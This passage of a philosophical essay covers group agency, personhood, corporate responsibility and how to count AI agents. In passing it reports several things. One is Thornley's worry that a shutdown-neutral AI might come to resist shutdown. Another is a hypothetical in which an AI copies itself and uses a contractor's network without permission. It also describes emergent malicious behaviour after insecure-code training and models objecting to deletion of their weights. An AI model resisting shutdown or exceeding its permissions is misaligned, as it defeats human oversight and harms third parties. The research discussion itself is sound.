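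Critics also reply that the waste comes from the veto rule, and that an individual with incomplete preferences could avoid it by following a different rule. The dispute matters to AI researchers because the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design systems that would not resist being shut down. If such a system had reason to complete its preferences, it might start to resist shutdown.

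### Coalitions at every scale

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a group should want to become a single utility maximiser. His alternative, which he introduced in *Coalitional agency* and developed in 2025, is to treat agents of every size, from the parts of a person's mind to companies and countries, as coalitions of smaller agents that compete and cooperate.

Ngo objects that Harsanyi's sum cannot protect the members' separate interests. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Depending on the weights, a weighted sum of their utilities is highest when Alice gets all the cake, highest when Bob does, or the same however they divide it. Tossing a coin for the cake can't score higher than both giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, although a coin toss seems fairer than either. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi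 in 1967.

The example is weaker if each slice is worth less to Alice and Bob than the one before, because the sum may then favour sharing. Even in Ngo's version, they might both agree in advance that the cake should go to whoever is cheaper to supply, if each had an equal chance of being that person. Ngo replies that each would then have a reason to lie about the cost, and that whoever got no cake would have a reason to break the agreement. His stronger objection is that a weighted sum gives members no reason to be honest or to keep their word.

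Ngo proposes that a coalition should instead agree on a procedure where each member does best by following it honestly. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, for example, neither has to trust the other. For larger coalitions, he suggests prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. He conjectures that rational agents who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this. Nobody has proved it, and he calls the work vague and tentative.

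Ngo finds some support in work by Andrew Critch. In it, agents with different beliefs bet their influence over a shared policy, and those who predict well gain control. Both gentlemen would welcome such a bet, since each expects to win. But the coalition's priorities then shift as predictions succeed or fail, so it no longer maximises one fixed utility function.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves theorems about when a coalition benefits all its members. It represents each agent's goals as probabilities, so an agent is better off the more likely the coalition makes the outcomes that agent already rates as likely. The members can never all gain by averaging their probabilities. They can sometimes all gain by multiplying them, as in Dietrich's rule, but only if there are at least three outcomes. The theorems show that such coalitions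 are possible, but not that any company or neural network is one.

Ngo also has to explain why a coalition is an agent. *Hierarchical Agency* requires a theory of this kind to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of thing. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent. Ngo admits that a decision procedure does not in general have beliefs or goals. He answers that the prices in the coalition's prediction market could count as its beliefs, and the results of its votes as its goals. But a betting exchange also has prices that respond to evidence, and few people would say that it believes a horse will win. The coalition would at least have to act on its prices, and Ngo has yet to show that its markets, auctions and votes would work together well enough for it to do so consistently.

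## Consciousness, responsibility and what makes a group agent a person

A group can have goals and act on them without being a person, just as a dog can. Anyone who believes in group persons therefore has to say what a group needs besides agency to be a person. Philosophers have given very different answers, so a group may be a person on one account but not on another.

### Value, reasoning or keeping one's word

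Scheler thought of persons above all as bearers of value. Konzelmann Ziv explains that on his theory each person has an ethos, a pattern of values to which she is particularly attached, and may experience it as a calling. For example, a doctor might feel that she has to work on an island with no other doctor, without thinking that every doctor has this duty. Scheler held that nations have an ethos too, rooted in what they love and hate.

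Konzelmann Ziv observes that we rarely speak of a group as having a calling, and she finds a possible reason in Husserl. He thought that a calling requires surveying one's life as a whole, and she adds that a calling feels urgent because life is running out. An orchestra or a state does not expect to die, but some groups do plan for their own end. The United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia spent years arranging how to finish its cases before it closed in 2017. A limited life therefore doesn't clearly separate individuals from groups, although a sceptic can say that only the tribunal's staff felt any urgency.

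It is also unclear how to count Scheler's collective persons. Szanto finds no definite test in Scheler for telling one from another, and suggests using Scheler's view that two different persons cannot bear the same value. This is of little practical help, because anyone unsure whether Austria-Hungary was one collective person or several will be just as unsure how many values were involved.

The American philosopher Carol Rovane has a clearer way of counting persons. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that a person is an agent with a single rational point of view, however many bodies it has. The agent works out from this point of view what to do, all things considered, and is committed to making it coherent. Suppose two sisters run a farm. If each bargains for what she wants, there are two points of view. If they pool everything they know and care about that bears on the farm and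 reason from it to one conclusion, then on Rovane's account they may form a single person as far as the farm is concerned. She also thinks one human being can contain several persons, if different parts of a life have separate points of view.

For Pettit, a group's personhood depends on whether others can address it and hold it to its word. Konzelmann Ziv quotes a 2003 essay in which he gives the name "institutional persons" to groups that avow attitudes and acknowledge them as their own, and puts them on a par with individual human beings. Avowing an attitude involves more than reporting it. Suppose a man says he will be at the station at six and doesn't come. If he was only predicting what he would do, as a friend of his might, he can say he misjudged himself. But if he gave his word, he can't excuse himself that way, or by saying he later changed his mind. A company can bind itself in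 the same way when an authorised spokesperson promises refunds to its customers.

The three accounts seem to give different results for two groups that caused trouble for Scheler's conditions.

| | What makes something a person | Partitioned Poland | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheler | It is a centre of acts that bears value and responsibility | Yes | No |
| Rovane | It reasons from one point of view | No | Only as far as its people reason as one |
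| Pettit | It can give its word and answer for keeping it | No | Yes |

Pettit's account best fits the ordinary idea that a person can answer for itself. It also explains why we complain to a company and not to a flock of birds. But it doesn't require a person to feel anything, and neither does Rovane's. Someone who thinks feeling is essential will object that a sophisticated machine could meet either account without being a person.

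### Is the United States conscious?

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, at least, should take group consciousness seriously. Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he first asks us to imagine two species of intelligent aliens. One resembles squid, with brains spread over several limbs that can detach and communicate by light signals. The other looks like woolly mammoths but has swarms of insects where we have neurons. If these creatures talked and behaved as we do, it would seem prejudiced to deny them consciousness because of what they were made of or because their parts did not touch.

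Schwitzgebel then describes the United States as a spread-out creature whose parts are people, who exchange huge amounts of information. The country reacts to threats, feeds itself through imports, monitors itself through a census, and talks to other countries through its diplomats. He claims that it has all the kinds of properties that materialists usually take as signs of consciousness. He doesn't conclude that it is conscious, since one could instead give up materialism or look for a better version of it.

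One reply is that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. This principle would rule out consciousness in the United States, but it is hard to justify. Block imagined a region of space where tiny intelligent beings fly ships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. If someone lived there and ate the local food, her body would gradually come to be made of these ships. It would be odd if she stopped being conscious even though neither her behaviour nor how her brain worked had changed.

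A better reply is that Schwitzgebel credits the country with too much. It talks to other countries through people who already know how to talk, whereas the squid speak without any speakers inside them. Not everything the citizens do intelligently is evidence of a further intelligence, just as a bus full of chess players is not itself good at chess. Schwitzgebel can answer that sending an aircraft carrier to a distant sea takes more than a number of clever individuals. That seems right, but it is evidence of organised agency, which groups can probably have without consciousness.

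List makes this separation himself. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), he tentatively argues that group agents such as companies and states have no experiences. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it works as a whole and not as a collection of independent parts. The theory also holds that where systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. A group overlaps with its members' brains, which are far more integrated. Some 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, while speech carries only about 39 bits of information a second from one person to another.

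Relying on the theory is risky, because more than a hundred researchers signed a letter in 2023 that called it pseudoscience. Schwitzgebel also notes that its rule about overlapping systems has a strange consequence. If a country ever became slightly more integrated than its citizens' brains, the citizens would all stop being conscious. But List's comparison of brains and groups has some force without the theory. If consciousness depends on dense and rapid connections of any kind, a committee is unlikely to be conscious, for much the same reason that James's twelve men cannot together think a sentence.

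Schmid defends group consciousness in a more modest form. In his chapter of the volume edited by Cusinato and Bruttomesso, he responds to the literary scholar Steven Connor, who thinks groups may have minds of some sort but, like zombies, have no inner experience. Schmid replies that anything with a mind must be aware of its attitudes as its own, because otherwise it would have no reason to make them consistent. On his view, a group's consciousness is just the plural self-awareness he finds in people who share a feeling, and there is nothing more to what it is like to be the group.

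List doesn't have to object to consciousness of this kind, because it adds no new subject of experience. But probably not every group agent has it. A bank may have a policy on foreign loans that most of its staff have never heard of, and a computer may reject any loan that breaks it. The bank keeps its decisions consistent without a shared awareness of the policy. So either the bank has no mind or Schmid is wrong to think that consistency requires self-awareness.

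### What people say about Acme

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz studied whether people ordinarily believe that groups are conscious. They asked people to rate sentences about a company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences were about deciding, wanting, intending, believing and knowing, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. Five others were about experiences, and their averages ranged from 2.1 for feeling excruciating pain to 4.7 for a sudden urge. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily credit a group with thoughts but not with experiences. They suggested that we ascribe beliefs to a thing based on how it behaves, but ascribe feelings based partly on what sort of body it has.

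Participants also thought it more natural to say that Acme was "upset about the court's recent ruling" than that it was "feeling upset". Adam Arico objected in 2010 that the first sentence also includes what the company is upset about. He found that sentences about a company's feelings sound more natural with some context. Bryce Huebner and colleagues reported the same year that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups, so the reluctance that Knobe and Prinz found may be partly cultural.

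Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols raise a more basic objection. In *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* (2013), they presented evidence that people take such sentences to be about a group's members. "Acme wants to change its image" would then mean roughly that the people who run Acme want this. "Acme is feeling excruciating pain" would sound odd because we would have to imagine a boardroom of people all in agony. If they are right, the original ratings are weak evidence about whether anyone believes in group minds, with or without feelings. As with the surveys about walking together, even a clear result would concern only people's concepts.

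### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

Pettit thinks a group can be responsible whether or not it feels anything. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

1. The agent faces a significant choice, between options that differ in value.
2. It can recognise how the options compare in value.
3. It can choose in the light of this comparison.

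We excuse a small child because he fails the second condition, and someone with an irresistible compulsion because she fails the third. Pettit holds that businesses, universities and churches routinely meet all three. A board of directors can consider whether a product is dangerous, vote on the question and withdraw the product from sale. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit also argues for this conclusion on the grounds that corporations are agents we can converse with, and that such agents are fit to be held responsible.

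The third condition is the most disputed. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act originates with the person who moves her own body to carry out her own intention. A company has no body, so its employees make all the movements. If they control what happens, it is hard to see what control the company has.

Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule hits the weak point in the glass, but if it hadn't, another almost certainly would have. So the boiling also explains the crack, because it made it nearly inevitable that some molecule would break the glass. Similarly, a company can arrange its affairs so that if one clerk does not send out the contracts, someone else will. The company then controls whether anyone sends the contracts, even though the clerk controls her own action.

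This explains well how two levels of control can fit together, but it doesn't show that the company is responsible. Boiling water can break glass without being to blame for it, and it may be that only the people who arranged the company's affairs are responsible. Pettit therefore needs cases where blaming individuals is not enough.

His best-known case is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, an officer thought he had seen the crewman on his way to do it, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers had earlier dismissed requests for such a light. The official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the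 company and several individuals with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, largely because they could not prove gross negligence against anyone senior enough to represent the company.

Pettit argues that blaming only individuals for harm done by a company can leave a deficit of responsibility. Each person's fault may be small or partly excusable, and even together these faults seem less serious than the harm. If the company itself was fit to be held responsible, we can blame it for the rest. Pettit adds that if we blamed only individuals, people could escape blame for serious harm by organising themselves so that no individual was responsible for much of it.

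The individualist can say that there is no deficit. Managers decide how a company reports dangers, so they can be at fault for a bad system even if they had no part in operating the doors. If nobody could reasonably have been expected to do better, the deaths were an accident, and our wish to blame someone is not evidence that anyone is to blame. If the company should have known about the doors, it should have had a better way of finding out, and only people could have introduced one. So if all of those people are excused, the company may be excused too.

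Group voting can produce a purer case. Suppose a factory's rules require a new filter if the old one is worn, if the river is unusually low, or if fish have been dying. Three managers vote on each ground separately. Each manager accepts a different ground, so all three think the factory needs a new filter. But each ground fails by two votes to one, so the factory keeps the old filter, and people downstream fall ill. Each manager can say that she voted honestly, followed a fair procedure and favoured replacing the filter.

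That is a stronger excuse than anyone had at Zeebrugge, but it weakens if the managers talk to each other. Once they discover that they all want a new filter, they can vote again, so it is irresponsible to keep the old one because of the earlier vote. For the company to be responsible and the managers blameless, the managers would have to be unable to discover their agreement or change the result, while the company could still respond to the danger. Such cases may be possible, but they must be uncommon.

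Joel Feinberg described a kind of fault that belongs to a group but not to its members. It is the last of four arrangements he distinguished, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*. In the first, a group can be liable although some members are blameless. In the second, every member has the same fault, whether or not it contributed to the harm. In the third, every member was at fault in a way that did contribute. In the fourth, the fault is collective and doesn't divide among the members. Feinberg's example is a train robbery by the outlaw Jesse James, in which the passengers could easily have overpowered him by rushing him together, though nobody had a duty to go first and be shot.

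The passengers had no way of deciding anything together, so this group fault does not require a group agent. It is more like a group's failure to meet a standard. Pettit's groups are different because we can address them. A ferry company can read the inquiry's report, apologise and install the lights, and it may do so because it expects people to go on holding it responsible. Pettit compares this to the way parents treat children as more responsible than they are to help them become so, and he thinks we can do something similar with nations. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but a weaker argument that they already deserve blame, since a parent's reproaches can help a child who does not yet deserve them.

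In 2007 British law moved closer to Pettit's view. Courts can now convict a company of manslaughter for gross negligence in how its senior management organised its work, without first finding one senior person guilty of the crime. An individualist can accept this law because of its effects on managers and shareholders.

### Answering for one another

Scheler holds that individuals are responsible for one another from the beginning, which he calls coresponsibility. Pettit, by contrast, looks for blame that remains after each individual has been assigned a share.

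Scheler thinks that in a life-community, such as a clan, the group bears the responsibility and each member only shares in it. One member can therefore stand in for another, as in a blood feud, where the victim's relatives may take revenge on the killer's brother. Zhang (2018), in *Max Scheler's Phenomenology of Solidarism*, translates Scheler's name for this as "representable" solidarity, though "replaceable" is perhaps clearer. In a society there is no solidarity, because people answer for others only if they have agreed to.

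The solidarity of a collective person is irreplaceable in that each member answers for herself and nobody can do this in her place. She is also coresponsible for every other member and for the whole. The collective person likewise answers for itself and is coresponsible for each member. Neither is the other's final authority, and Scheler thinks that both answer to God.

According to Szanto, Scheler holds that people are responsible for a particular act only if they helped to cause it and willed it, so his view doesn't make everyone guilty of everything. When German soldiers burned much of Leuven in August 1914 and killed 248 civilians there, a baker in Munich was not responsible for the killings. But on Scheler's view she was coresponsible for the moral state of the nation whose soldiers carried them out. Scheler thought she should ask herself what would have been different if she had been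 a better person, and not only whether she could have done better as a baker or as a subject of the Kaiser. *The Genius of War, the Genius of Peace*, a chapter by Nicolas de Warren, quotes this question.

Zhang explains that Scheler bases this principle on the claims that belonging to a community of persons is part of what it is to be a person, and that morally relevant acts are reciprocal by nature, so that love, for instance, calls for love in return. If the baker is cold to her apprentice, she wrongs him and also prevents whatever kindness he might have shown in response, to her or to people she will never meet.

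We can't trace all the effects of what we do to one another, so coresponsibility is very hard to measure. The baker's coldness may have made her apprentice crueller, or it may have had no effect. Scheler's principle is more useful for examining oneself than for accusing others. A court could hardly use it, and the people of Leuven had a more urgent need to know who gave the orders.

Scheler also says that each person has a part in a collective guilt that no sum of individual guilt can equal. A joint debt shows how this might be possible. If three people jointly borrow £900, the lender can demand the whole amount from any of them, but together they do not owe £2,700, because each owes the same debt. Similarly, three people who plan a murder together may each be guilty of the whole murder, although there is only one. Scheler's claim about sums is plausible, but it does not show that a collective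 person bears the guilt, because guilt can fail to add up even if only individuals are guilty.

After changing his mind about the First World War, Scheler applied the idea to Europe. He wrote of an "inseparably interwoven common guilt" for the war and called for all of Europe's peoples to repent. De Warren reports that Scheler did not want Germany singled out. Asking every nation to examine itself was partly generous, but it was also convenient for a German to ask this of the Belgians, whose country Germany had invaded. Hannah Arendt later warned that where everyone is guilty, nobody can be judged. Scheler's theory does not have this result, because coresponsibility leaves each person's own responsibility intact, but somebody still has to insist on that individual responsibility as well as the shared kind.

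### The war and the individual

A group person with claims of its own may be dangerous to the people in it. Szanto's fourth requirement, that the group must not override individuals, becomes more serious the better the group meets his requirements of integrity and moral standing. Scheler's writings on the war are a good test because they apply his theory to a state that was asking people to give their lives.

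In *The Genius of War and the German War*, which he finished in November 1914, Scheler presented the war as a chance to escape capitalism and individualism, and a German victory as a service to the highest values. De Warren writes that Scheler even defended the destruction of Leuven's university library, with some 300,000 books. In *War as Communal Experience*, Scheler claimed that all Germans were living through one great experience, far richer than anything one of them could feel alone. Szanto reports that in the same essay he allowed the state to make demands on individuals for its own sake, partly because it would outlive them.

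Schmid takes seriously Connor's charge that talk of collective emotion is political ideology. He shows that the central idea of Scheler's war essay is the same idea of feeling together that Scheler had illustrated with two parents beside their dead child. Schmid considers three responses. The first is to insist that the shared enthusiasm for war was real, however deplorable. The second is to say that Scheler applied a good idea to the wrong case. The third, which Schmid recommends, is to accept that ideas of this kind always carry some view of how people ought to live together, and to examine that view openly.

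Scheler chose the second response. After the war he decided that the enthusiasm had not been true feeling-together but emotional identification, in which people lose their sense of being distinct. This probably described 1914 better. But he had been certain of his earlier description, and seems to have changed his mind only after the cause was lost. If Scheler could not apply his own distinction during the war, it offered little protection to anyone else.

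He did hold that a person's value as an individual does not depend on her value as a member, and this principle should have protected individuals. In *Formalism*, he allows the state to demand a person's life in extreme cases, but never her conscience, her salvation or her unlimited devotion. He adds that people can have a moral right to rebel against the state. Even the essay on communal experience says that a state may make demands only if it respects the eternal value of individuals.

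Szanto uses these passages to defend Scheler. He thinks Scheler accepts that belonging to a group helps to make us persons and that we have responsibilities to it, but not that our personhood or our value comes from the group. In Szanto's view, this is compatible with protecting the individual. He also argues that whether there are communal experiences is a separate matter from what the state may demand, so someone can believe in the experiences and still reject the demands.

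This answers the charge that Scheler's theory implies collectivism, but only partly answers the worry that it gives individuals too little protection. Two things can have independent value and still conflict, and their independence doesn't determine which should give way. Scheler says that conscience should prevail, but he doesn't say who decides when it is at stake. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, men could ask a tribunal to exempt them on grounds of conscience, and about 16,000 refused to fight. German law gave men no such right. In this respect Britain, which Scheler despised for its utilitarianism, came closer to his principle than Germany did.

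The permission to take lives also depends on Scheler's religious views. If a person's salvation matters more than her life, a state that sends her to her death but leaves her conscience alone has spared what matters most, but someone who doesn't believe in salvation will think the state has taken everything. Scheler can't blame this on others misusing his theory, because in 1916, as de Warren notes, he called the war books applications of his ethics. The 1926 preface no longer mentions them.

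Scheler's view poses a further risk to individuals, unrelated to the group's own value, because he judged a community by how far it promotes persons of the highest value. Zhang quotes him as saying that history should provide conditions in which "the most valuable persons" can come to the fore, and Szanto calls Scheler an unmistakable elitist. List and Pettit would decide whether a group person should exist by considering the rights and benefits of everyone it affects, members or not. That is a much better safeguard for a person whom nobody considers especially valuable.

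Rovane faces a version of the same problem. The more completely the two sisters reason as one, the less either has a separate point of view about the farm. To object to a plan, a sister has to stop being part of the person who made it. Rovane can reply that the sisters chose this and that each keeps the rest of her life. But a project that took up all of a sister's time would leave her little outside it from which to object. Pettit's groups require less of their members, who can vote against a decision, publicly disagree and still help carry it out.

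Adam Waytz and Liane Young report some evidence in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012) that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. People also hold more unified groups more responsible for what they do. A theory that treats a company as a person might therefore lead people to see its staff as parts, even if that contradicts the theory.

Szanto accepts that if Scheler is right, we may have to grant collective persons the same respect and protection as individuals, and perhaps a right to go on existing. He mentions the English clergyman John Neville Figgis, who in 1913 compared denying the personality of some corporations to denying the personality of slaves. The comparison is hard to accept if a corporation experiences nothing. List denies, based on his argument about consciousness, that group agents have the moral status of human beings, although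 they can have duties. If he is right, a government that dissolves a company may wrong its employees, owners or customers, but it does not wrong the company as it would wrong a person by killing her.

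## What counts as one AI agent

People who disagree about whether a company is to blame for some harm usually know which company they mean and who works for it. With AI systems, it can be unclear how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI system called Claude improve his internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' AI systems, including small, cheap systems that look for nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small systems no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy of Claude that apparently approved the connection.

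Claude and its copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need an answer, because AI systems may do harm without asking or telling any human, and a penalty can deter such a system only if it falls on the system that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues want to identify stable units with coherent goals, but they admit that goals don't reliably belong to any one model, copy or conversation.

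One proposed solution is to create the units by law. AI systems would run a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and able to act only through a secure digital certificate. These systems would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. This might make clear whom to sue, but one corporation can contain many agents, as Siemens does, so we would still not know how many agents there were.

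### List on machines and groups

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies and states. He thinks that anything that has representations and goals and can act on them is an agent, whatever it is made of. He therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. Companies and AI systems both combine information from many sources and revise their beliefs, and each has to be reasonably rational as a whole.

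People make up a company, but they only build and operate an AI system. List and Pettit used their impossibility theorem to argue that a company's attitudes aren't reducible to its members' attitudes, even though they depend on them. List thinks no such theorem is needed for a driverless car, because its attitudes don't supervene on those of its designers. He compares designers to parents, who help make their daughter the person she is but don't normally answer for what she does as an adult. An AI system may also run with little human input, whereas a company can't act unless some of its members do.

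One might object that a company can respond to moral reasons only because it has members who can, and an AI system has no such members. List replies that only the capacity of the whole matters, however it arises. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they or their legal representatives were fit to be held responsible.

List's conditions help us decide whether something is an agent once we have picked it out. Picking out a driverless car or a drone is easy because it has a body, but with a language model there are several things we could pick out.

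### A thousand conversations

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training fixes billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program responds to any text. When someone uses a chatbot, at least five things could be the agent:

- the trained weights, which stay the same whoever is using them
- a running copy, meaning particular hardware that runs the weights for a time
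- one conversation, whatever hardware processes it
- the character that the model presents, such as a helpful assistant
- the model together with its tools and memory, such as a calendar it can edit and notes it keeps about a customer

Suppose a company uses one model to serve a thousand conversations at once, on twenty servers that each handle fifty. The conversations involve 700 customers, and the company keeps one memory file for each customer. In ten of the conversations, the character changes halfway through from the usual assistant to "Aura", who claims to be conscious.

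| What we count as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | 1 |
| A running copy | 20 |
| A conversation | 1,000 |
| A character within one conversation | 1,010 |
| A character wherever it appears | 2 |
| The model with one customer's tools and memory | 700 |

Some of these counts may be right for different purposes. An engineer replacing a server needs to know how many copies are running, while someone wondering whether her chatbot will keep a secret needs to know which conversations share a memory. But if we want to know how many things have beliefs and goals, we need a reason to prefer one count over the others.

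### What a user talks to

In a 2025 paper on this problem, the philosopher David Chalmers calls the systems we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, which lets him discuss how they behave without deciding whether their beliefs are real. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he identifies these systems with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not with models or hardware.

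*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons. He thinks the thing we talk to should be a unified system that processes what we type, lasts through the conversation, and has fairly coherent beliefs and desires that match those it appears to have. The weights fit this description poorly because they are abstract, don't change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware also fits poorly because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

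The remaining candidate is the conversation, but a service may switch models partway through, for example to pass a hard question to a more capable model. Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over. If the company switched models once in forty of our thousand conversations, Chalmers would still count a thousand agents, while Beckmann and Butlin would count 1,040.

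The argument depends on how a model keeps track of what it is doing. As it processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and they found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If a different model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the stored plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

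The plan to write "rabbit" was not in the transcript, so it is also a good reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. But Birch was asking what could be conscious, and a conversation might be an agent even if it isn't conscious.

The example is less decisive against Chalmers. A customer may ask for a train ticket to Leeds, and one model may find the times before another books the ticket. The goal survives the switch because it is in the transcript, much as a court's business survives a change of judges because the court keeps records. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a conversation can survive a move between servers, although the new server usually has to rebuild the stored numbers from the transcript. They argue that the same weights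 will rebuild nearly the same states. But then survival depends on the states having the same content, which they concede a different model could in principle recreate. For the purposes of agency, it seems best to say that a conversation survives a change of model to the extent that its goals and beliefs do.

### Characters and memories

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on mechanics and neglecting phenomenology, or how things appear in experience. Users usually encounter a character with a name and a manner. Beckmann and Butlin think some characters are more than a passing performance. When researchers trained models on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, the models also behaved maliciously on unrelated subjects, as if the training had brought out a whole character.

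Beckmann and Butlin also took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had taken on the character Aura. They changed some of the numbers the model had stored during its replies but left the text alone. When asked "who are you?" before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards it called itself a "language model" every time. The character therefore seems to depend partly on what the model has stored, not only on the text. They describe this small experiment on one model as preliminary.

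If characters are the agents, a conversation that passes from the assistant to Aura contains two agents. But Aura then starts with access to everything the assistant had stored. We usually think that the railway worker Phineas Gage was the same man, with his memories and a different personality, after an iron rod went through his brain, even though people said he was "no longer Gage".

Or there may be only one Aura, who appears in many conversations. A customer who loses her account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation may well feel that she has found the same companion, even though this Aura doesn't remember her.

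Engineers often distinguish agents by memory as well as by character. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes software that gives each personal AI agent a fixed file setting out its role and style, and a memory it doesn't share with other agents, even those running in the same process. The surrounding software can also affect which character a model adopts. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents reliably kept to a character while system-level instructions maintained it. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the conversation history could either sustain or undermine the character.

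Asking the system what it is doesn't help much. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave five models different descriptions of themselves. When described as agents with tools, the models objected to the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. Four of the five objected less often under this description than under one that identified them with their weights. A model's view of what would destroy it evidently depends in part on what it has been told.

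### Several voices in one answer

A single conversation might also contain several agents. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and it often reads like a discussion, with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the working of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems. They used another language model to look for signs of conversation and compared the results with those for ordinary models. After allowing for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's working was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

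The judging model also estimated the number of voices and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical one that checked assumptions. To test the model, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, where 1 would be perfect. It assigned words to the right person 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four.

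Those debates all had at least two speakers, so the test shows that the judge can tell several people apart, but not whether it can recognise one person arguing with herself. The judge would presumably report several speakers in one of Plato's dialogues, even though Plato wrote every part.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversation helps. They used number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal feature that is active when people express surprise in conversation, such as by saying "Oh!". Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and it fell to 23.8 per cent when they pushed the feature the other way. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results much more often. Other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy by only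 about four points more than features unrelated to conversation. The large gain may therefore have more to do with noticing mistakes than with conversation.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded a small model only for correct and properly formatted answers. Its accuracy on the puzzle rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself more, without being rewarded for doing so. Partway through training, the judge found two distinct characters in the model's reasoning who referred to themselves as "we". Models that first learned from written dialogues improved faster than those that learned from monologues about the same problems.

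These results are good evidence that a model reasons better when its reasoning takes the form of a conversation. They don't show that the voices are agents, and Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. Some researchers use "agent" much more loosely. *DialogueReason* (2025) attributes the word "Wait" in a model's reasoning to a "reflection agent", following the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simple parts. Each of Minsky's parts performs a basic function, which doesn't require beliefs and goals.

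The voices in a model's reasoning have little private information and few interests of their own. The same weights produce them all, each can draw on whatever the others have written, and training rewards only their common answer. A sceptical voice that disappears after two sentences has nothing to gain by winning the argument. Three workers who run a company, by contrast, have separate wages and can keep information from one another. A coalitional account such as Ngo's might still treat the voices as very small agents, but it is simpler to say that one agent is deliberating.

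### One point of view, one centre of acts

Rovane's test, whether there is a single rational point of view, supports this reading. The voices contradict one another, but they are working towards one answer, and a contradiction gives the model a reason to go back and check. The training experiment provides some evidence against it. Kim and colleagues found that questions and conflicts increased but reconciliation hardly did, and they suggest that the approaches were competing rather than cooperating. But a person who gives up on one method for solving a puzzle and tries another doesn't reconcile the two either, so competing approaches can still belong to one agent.

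The same test counts against treating the weights, or one character in many conversations, as a single agent. Suppose one customer tells the assistant that a bridge has closed, and another tells it that the bridge is open. A person who heard both would wonder which was true, but neither conversation has access to the other. Beckmann and Butlin, who discuss a similar case, think this may be no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person can remember an earlier belief and correct it, which isn't possible across parallel conversations.

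A conversation passes the test fairly well as long as its character stays stable. If a customer's conversations share a memory, and the software deals with conflicts between them, the model with that memory may be a better candidate for a single agent than each conversation. Our example would then contain about 700 agents. If the software only stores notes that the model seldom uses, the number is closer to a thousand.

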